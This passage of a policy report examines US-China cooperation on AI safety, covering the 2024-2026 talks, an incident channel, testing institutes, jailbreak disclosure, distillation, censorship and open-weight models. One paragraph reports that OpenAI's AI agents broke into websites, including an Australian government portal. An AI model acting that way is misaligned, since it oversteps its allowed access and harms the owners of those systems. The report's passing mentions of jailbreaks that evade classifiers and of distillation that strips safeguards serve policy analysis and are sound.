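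Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, agrees with Chan but wants cooperation to grow in small steps, deal only with particular dangers such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, and leave political values aside. Qi suggests that both countries start by separately adopting basic practices, such as safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, the form of cooperation that exposes the fewest secrets.

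Qi also warns that measures against misuse must not hold back poorer countries, and prefers technical safeguards to broad limits on who may have capable AI. Many of the defences applied to traffic between users and a model depend on someone limiting access, so this preference rules them out too.

Zheng thinks cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from sufficient, because people who misuse AI can move to a third country. The two should first agree on a few red lines and then promote them through the United Nations.

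### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Zheng, the talks produced no substantive result, partly because the two sides saw different threats. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In 2026, Chinese and US officials took up AI again as part of their trade negotiations. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had just held their first AI dialogue within those negotiations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

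The firmest commitments date from President Xi's visit to Washington the same week. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that both governments describe the same two results, a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, since the White House now says "super intelligence". The incident channel came from this September meeting, not from Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

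The channel meets a real need. In 2026, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. The two militaries already hold talks on crisis communication, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a two-day meeting in Washington in early November.

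The usefulness of the AI channel will depend on details that neither government has made public. The investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident (a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash) and who answers at each end. A newly discovered universal jailbreak might not count as an incident, because it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

The results of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less certain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According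 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements include the military agreement.

The day after the summit, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start. At the summit, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he wants a private deal with Xi and no wider rules, but such a deal would leave out the third countries that worry Zheng.

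It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said in September that the dialogue would meet by November. The report from Taiwan gave the date as 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026), an opinion piece published three days before that date, still described the dialogue as planned for November, which suggests that the Shenzhen summit did not count as the promised dialogue.

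Both sides have described what they would like to discuss. Bessent expected an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release. If this goes ahead, it could include tests of how well safeguards survive tampering, though he did not mention them. On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the negotiations, lists three topics:

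- a common scale for grading AI risks
- rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what follows if it does not
- a broader framework that gives China a full part and other countries a voice

These are only proposals. An agreed scale would have to come before most of Chan's guidelines, because the countries can't forbid the same dangers until they agree on what those dangers are. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

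### Institutes and companies

Public institutes that test AI models already share some methods across borders. Bucknall and colleagues describe a trial by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that used testing software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's model o1 together before its release in 2024. China was not a founding member of the network. Chinese developers can still download Inspect and Moonshot, as anyone can, but this doesn't give them the results of private tests.

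Chinese and American experts work together on reviews of the evidence, such as the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in which both countries were among the 30 taking part. Since 2017, researchers in China have also been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Joint papers are probably the easiest way to share training methods and tamper tests, since they need no agreement between governments.

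In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, all American companies at the time, agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models and threats from people who misuse them. China has a separate set of voluntary safety commitments, which a research institute under its industry ministry published in 2024 and 17 companies initially signed. The two groups of companies have no known channel for sending each other urgent warnings.

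A person who discovers a jailbreak can report it to the company whose model it affects, and Anthropic has paid bounties for such reports. But a jailbreak that gets past one company's classifier may get past others too. The Forum's members can warn each other, while a Chinese company with a similar classifier would have to wait until someone published the method, when attackers would learn of it as well. Forum members and Chinese companies could send each other a short description of the weakness, without the prompt or any customer data. By the four-risk test, that would be one of the less risky things to share.

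### Copying, privacy and censorship

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of illicit distillation, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which all publish open-weight models. Defences built into the weights would be particularly valuable in such models, yet American companies have reason to trust these developers least. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so helping the developers add safeguards would make the copies less dangerous. An American company might still see this help as a reward for the copying.

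American export controls give China its own reasons for distrust, and a Chinese company might well suspect that a classifier from an American competitor contained a hidden weakness. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Washington has introduced new controls to stop chip smuggling and to prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries. On 4 December, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop verification tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws. The same approach would work for training methods and tamper tests, but not for a classifier whose owner wants to keep attackers from practising on it.

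Privacy law limits what companies can exchange about their users. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American rule that took effect in 2025 restricts Chinese access to large collections of sensitive personal data about Americans. These laws would probably allow companies to share a description of an attack method, but could stop them from sharing the account records needed to recognise the same person on two services.

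A government could also abuse such records by using a shared list of suspects to find dissidents, or by reporting a critic as a misuser to get the person banned. Anthropic counts some state surveillance as misuse that some governments would consider ordinary security work.

The countries also disagree about what a safeguard should block. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter that meets Chinese law may have to block political speech that an American company would allow. Even Chan's list of threats includes misinformation, and the two governments would find it hard to agree on examples of it. They should find it easier to agree about nerve gas or engineered viruses. A shared list limited to such weapons would leave out much of what companies now count as misuse, including scams and influence operations, but it would cover the misuse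 that could kill the most people.

### Open weights as Chinese policy

Even if rival countries fully agreed on classifiers and account monitoring, these defences would not cover models that people run on their own machines, and China's leaders promote such models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi urged countries in July to use open-source AI. He later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. A demand that China stop publishing weights would therefore conflict with both its foreign policy and its AI companies' business. American companies, including OpenAI and Amazon, also publish weights.

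Beijing may accept some limits, though. Anews reports that the Chinese government has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. If the controls covered downloadable weights, they could keep some of the most dangerous models out of circulation. No training method tested so far can do that once the weights are public. If the controls covered only software that companies sell abroad, they would make little difference to someone who can download a model for free.

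For models that developers publish, the most useful things to share are how to filter training data and how to test a model against a determined attacker before release. Countries can share both without handing over weights, customer records or dangerous documents. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning a version to be harmful, and Moonshot or Zhipu could do the same with their next models and publish the results. These tests could help protect China as well as the United States, since criminals in China can download the same weights.
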